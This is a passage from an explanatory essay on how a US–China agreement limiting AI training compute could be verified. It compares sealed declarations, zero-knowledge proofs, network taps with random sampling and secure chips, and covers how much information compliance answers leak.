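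Suppose an agreement limits runs to 10^27 FLOP, and the specimen's lab has sealed its total of 1.1×10^26. In units of 10^24, the limit is 1,000 and the run is 110, leaving 890 unused. The lab writes 890 in binary, as 1101111010, and seals each of the ten digits separately, using a special kind of seal that lets anyone add sealed numbers without opening them. The lab then proves that every sealed digit is a 0 or a 1, and that the digits, weighted from 512 down to 1, add up to 1,000 minus the sealed size of the run. A number written this way can't be negative, so the rival learns that the run didn't exceed the limit and learns nothing else.

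This part is mature. An ordinary computer can produce such a proof quickly, and some cryptocurrencies have long used similar proofs to hide payment amounts. But the proof is about the number in the sealed report, and that number could still be false.

To prove more, the lab would have to show that the training itself took place as described. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of training, including every update to the model's parameters, and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. It calls fine-tuning the natural place to start, because the developer adjusts only a small part of a finished model. Proving a frontier model's full training run would be far harder. If each proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the step it covered (an invented figure), the specimen's 20,000 chips would need about 246 years to prove 90 days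 of training.

A proof that takes less computing certifies a property of the result, such as how well the finished model does on inputs an auditor chose. The computing needed for this proof doesn't grow with the number of training steps. But it doesn't show how much computing the lab used, and a proof about one run can't establish that the lab did no others. Baker and colleagues treat checking declared work as a separate task from ruling out undeclared work, which needs evidence from the data centres.

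### Records from the hardware

For a cluster as small as the specimen's, simple measurements might be enough to prove compliance. Even at peak speed, its 20,000 chips would take 289 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a device that measured the number of chips and how long they had run could confirm that a 90-day run was legal. It could report "under the limit" without revealing either figure.

Nuclear specialists have developed the same idea for checking warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes "information barriers", which let an instrument take sensitive measurements but keep them inside a protected system. The inspector gets only what is needed to accept or reject the warhead. Some measurements are so detailed that it is hard to prove they hold no secrets, so the paper proposes recording only a few simple counts instead of the full spectrum.

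Larger clusters need records of what the chips were doing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, combines sealed records with random checks. In the specimen's data centre, devices called network taps would copy the traffic between servers and fingerprint it. Beijing would receive the signed fingerprints, and the lab would store the readable data. Beijing could then pick, say, 1,000 records at random. The lab would load them into an isolated computer system at the site, which would repeat the work and check it against the lab's declaration. The system would output only an answer in an agreed format, such as "all 1,000 records match the declared run".

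Sampling reduces the number of records that need checking. If one record in a thousand didn't match, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one mismatch 63 per cent of the time, and a sample of 5,000 more than 99 per cent of the time.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because several devices from different suppliers would do the same calculation and compare results. The lab would receive a copy of everything a tap sent out. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Zero-knowledge proofs are only a backup in this plan, for use "if and when they mature".

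Cankaya also argues that checking a model's total training FLOP isn't enough to catch secret development, and wants records that can identify every piece of AI work. The lab would then have to store far more sensitive data than a training-run report contains, even though the rival would see less of it. An agreement that only limits the size of runs may not need such detailed records.

Chips could keep their own records instead. Baker and colleagues think built-in security features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But a government would have to trust a chip's makers, and owners might have to replace older chips. Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, estimate that features that could resist a state would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions could be ready in months. They saw no significant progress in the year after that study.

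Verification work outside the chips has reached the stage of small pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot of network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. At 32 chips to a rack, the specimen would fill 625 racks. Amodo also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to break the monitoring and publishes both the failures and the successes. *Glass Perimeter*, a proposal on LessWrong, would split the fibre-optic signals at the edge of a building so that both sides could see all the data that left. *If you can't trust then verify* acknowledges that this proposal is still at an early stage.

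| Method | What Beijing would receive about the specimen | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | What the inspectors see, or their conclusion | Usable now, but takes many people |
| Sealed declaration | A fingerprint, and the report if it is opened | Usable now, once governments agree a format |
| Proof that the sealed FLOP figure is under the limit | Yes or no | Usable now, but doesn't show that the figure is true |
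| Network taps and repeated calculations | Fingerprints, then answers about samples | Small pilots |
| Records from secure chips | Signed records or a yes-or-no answer | Probably years away for use against a state |
| Proof of a whole frontier training run | Yes or no | Research |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, though inspectors alone can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper's most demanding level of checking, which combines short-notice visits, hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. That seems plausible for a limit on training compute, but a government that wanted to start next year would have to rely mostly on inspectors and sealed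 reports.

### What a yes-or-no answer gives away

Even a perfect compliance answer contains some information. Researchers measure it in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a question with two equally likely outcomes. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), which uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a person wrote a text, counts one bit for each decision to accept or reject. If Beijing is already 99 per cent sure that the specimen run is legal, the answer will give it only about 0.08 bits on average.

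The rival can learn much more if it chooses the question. Suppose it estimates that the run used between 0.5×10^26 and 3×10^26 FLOP, and it may ask whether the run used less than any figure it names. If it picks a figure in the middle of its range each time and the answers are accurate, it can narrow the range from a factor of 6 to 2.4 with one question, 1.6 with two, 1.25 with three and 1.12 with four. It would then know the run's size to within about 6 per cent either way. An agreement would therefore have to fix the limit in advance and allow only one question about each run.

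The timing of an answer can reveal as much as its content. If a proof arrives whenever a run ends, the specimen's proof on 31 March reveals the end date, and the rival can use it to forecast the model's release. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving what an AI service did, is unusual in listing everything outsiders can still learn, including usage counts, response times, model updates and outages. The design deliberately omits any running total of requests.

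Governments could follow that example by giving one answer for the whole country on the same day every quarter, even if no lab had done a large run. Beijing would then learn nothing about the number of runs or which labs did them. But a "no" wouldn't show which lab had broken the rule, so the government would have to open at least some of the sealed reports to find out.

Compliance answers work much better for a limit than for an agreement meant to give warning, such as Daley's reference case, in which the two sides only declare their runs. Beijing would learn nothing about upcoming runs from a quarterly "yes, we declared everything", so Washington would still have to give notice of each large run before it started.

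### Filterability

Daley proposes judging all these arrangements by a standard called filterability. A monitoring system meets it if the evidence of compliance is separate from everything else the system could reveal, and if the monitored country can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore other secrets does not meet the standard.

The IAEA's rules are weak by this standard, since Iran can't check for itself what happened to its letters. The MIRI draft requires a log of who looks at a lab's training data, but removes the filter between the technical body and the two governments. Sealed declarations do much better, because the lab knows exactly what it has handed over. Cankaya's network taps might too, if the lab can inspect everything they send out.

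Daley wants a technical body to measure what each method leaks, including when the rival repeats its questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure as evidence that this is possible. That work measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Daley doesn't think it shows that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state, and calls it a conjecture that any system for monitoring frontier computing ever could. A filter also can't control what a rival works out from its own satellites and spies.

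False alarms could undo much of the protection. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of pieces of AI work a day. If it screened two million and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise two false alarms a day. A faulty chip or a software error can look the same as cheating, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps for investigating a mismatch, each revealing more than the last. A lab that had to take those steps twice a day might show the rival far more than the six fields of a training-run report.
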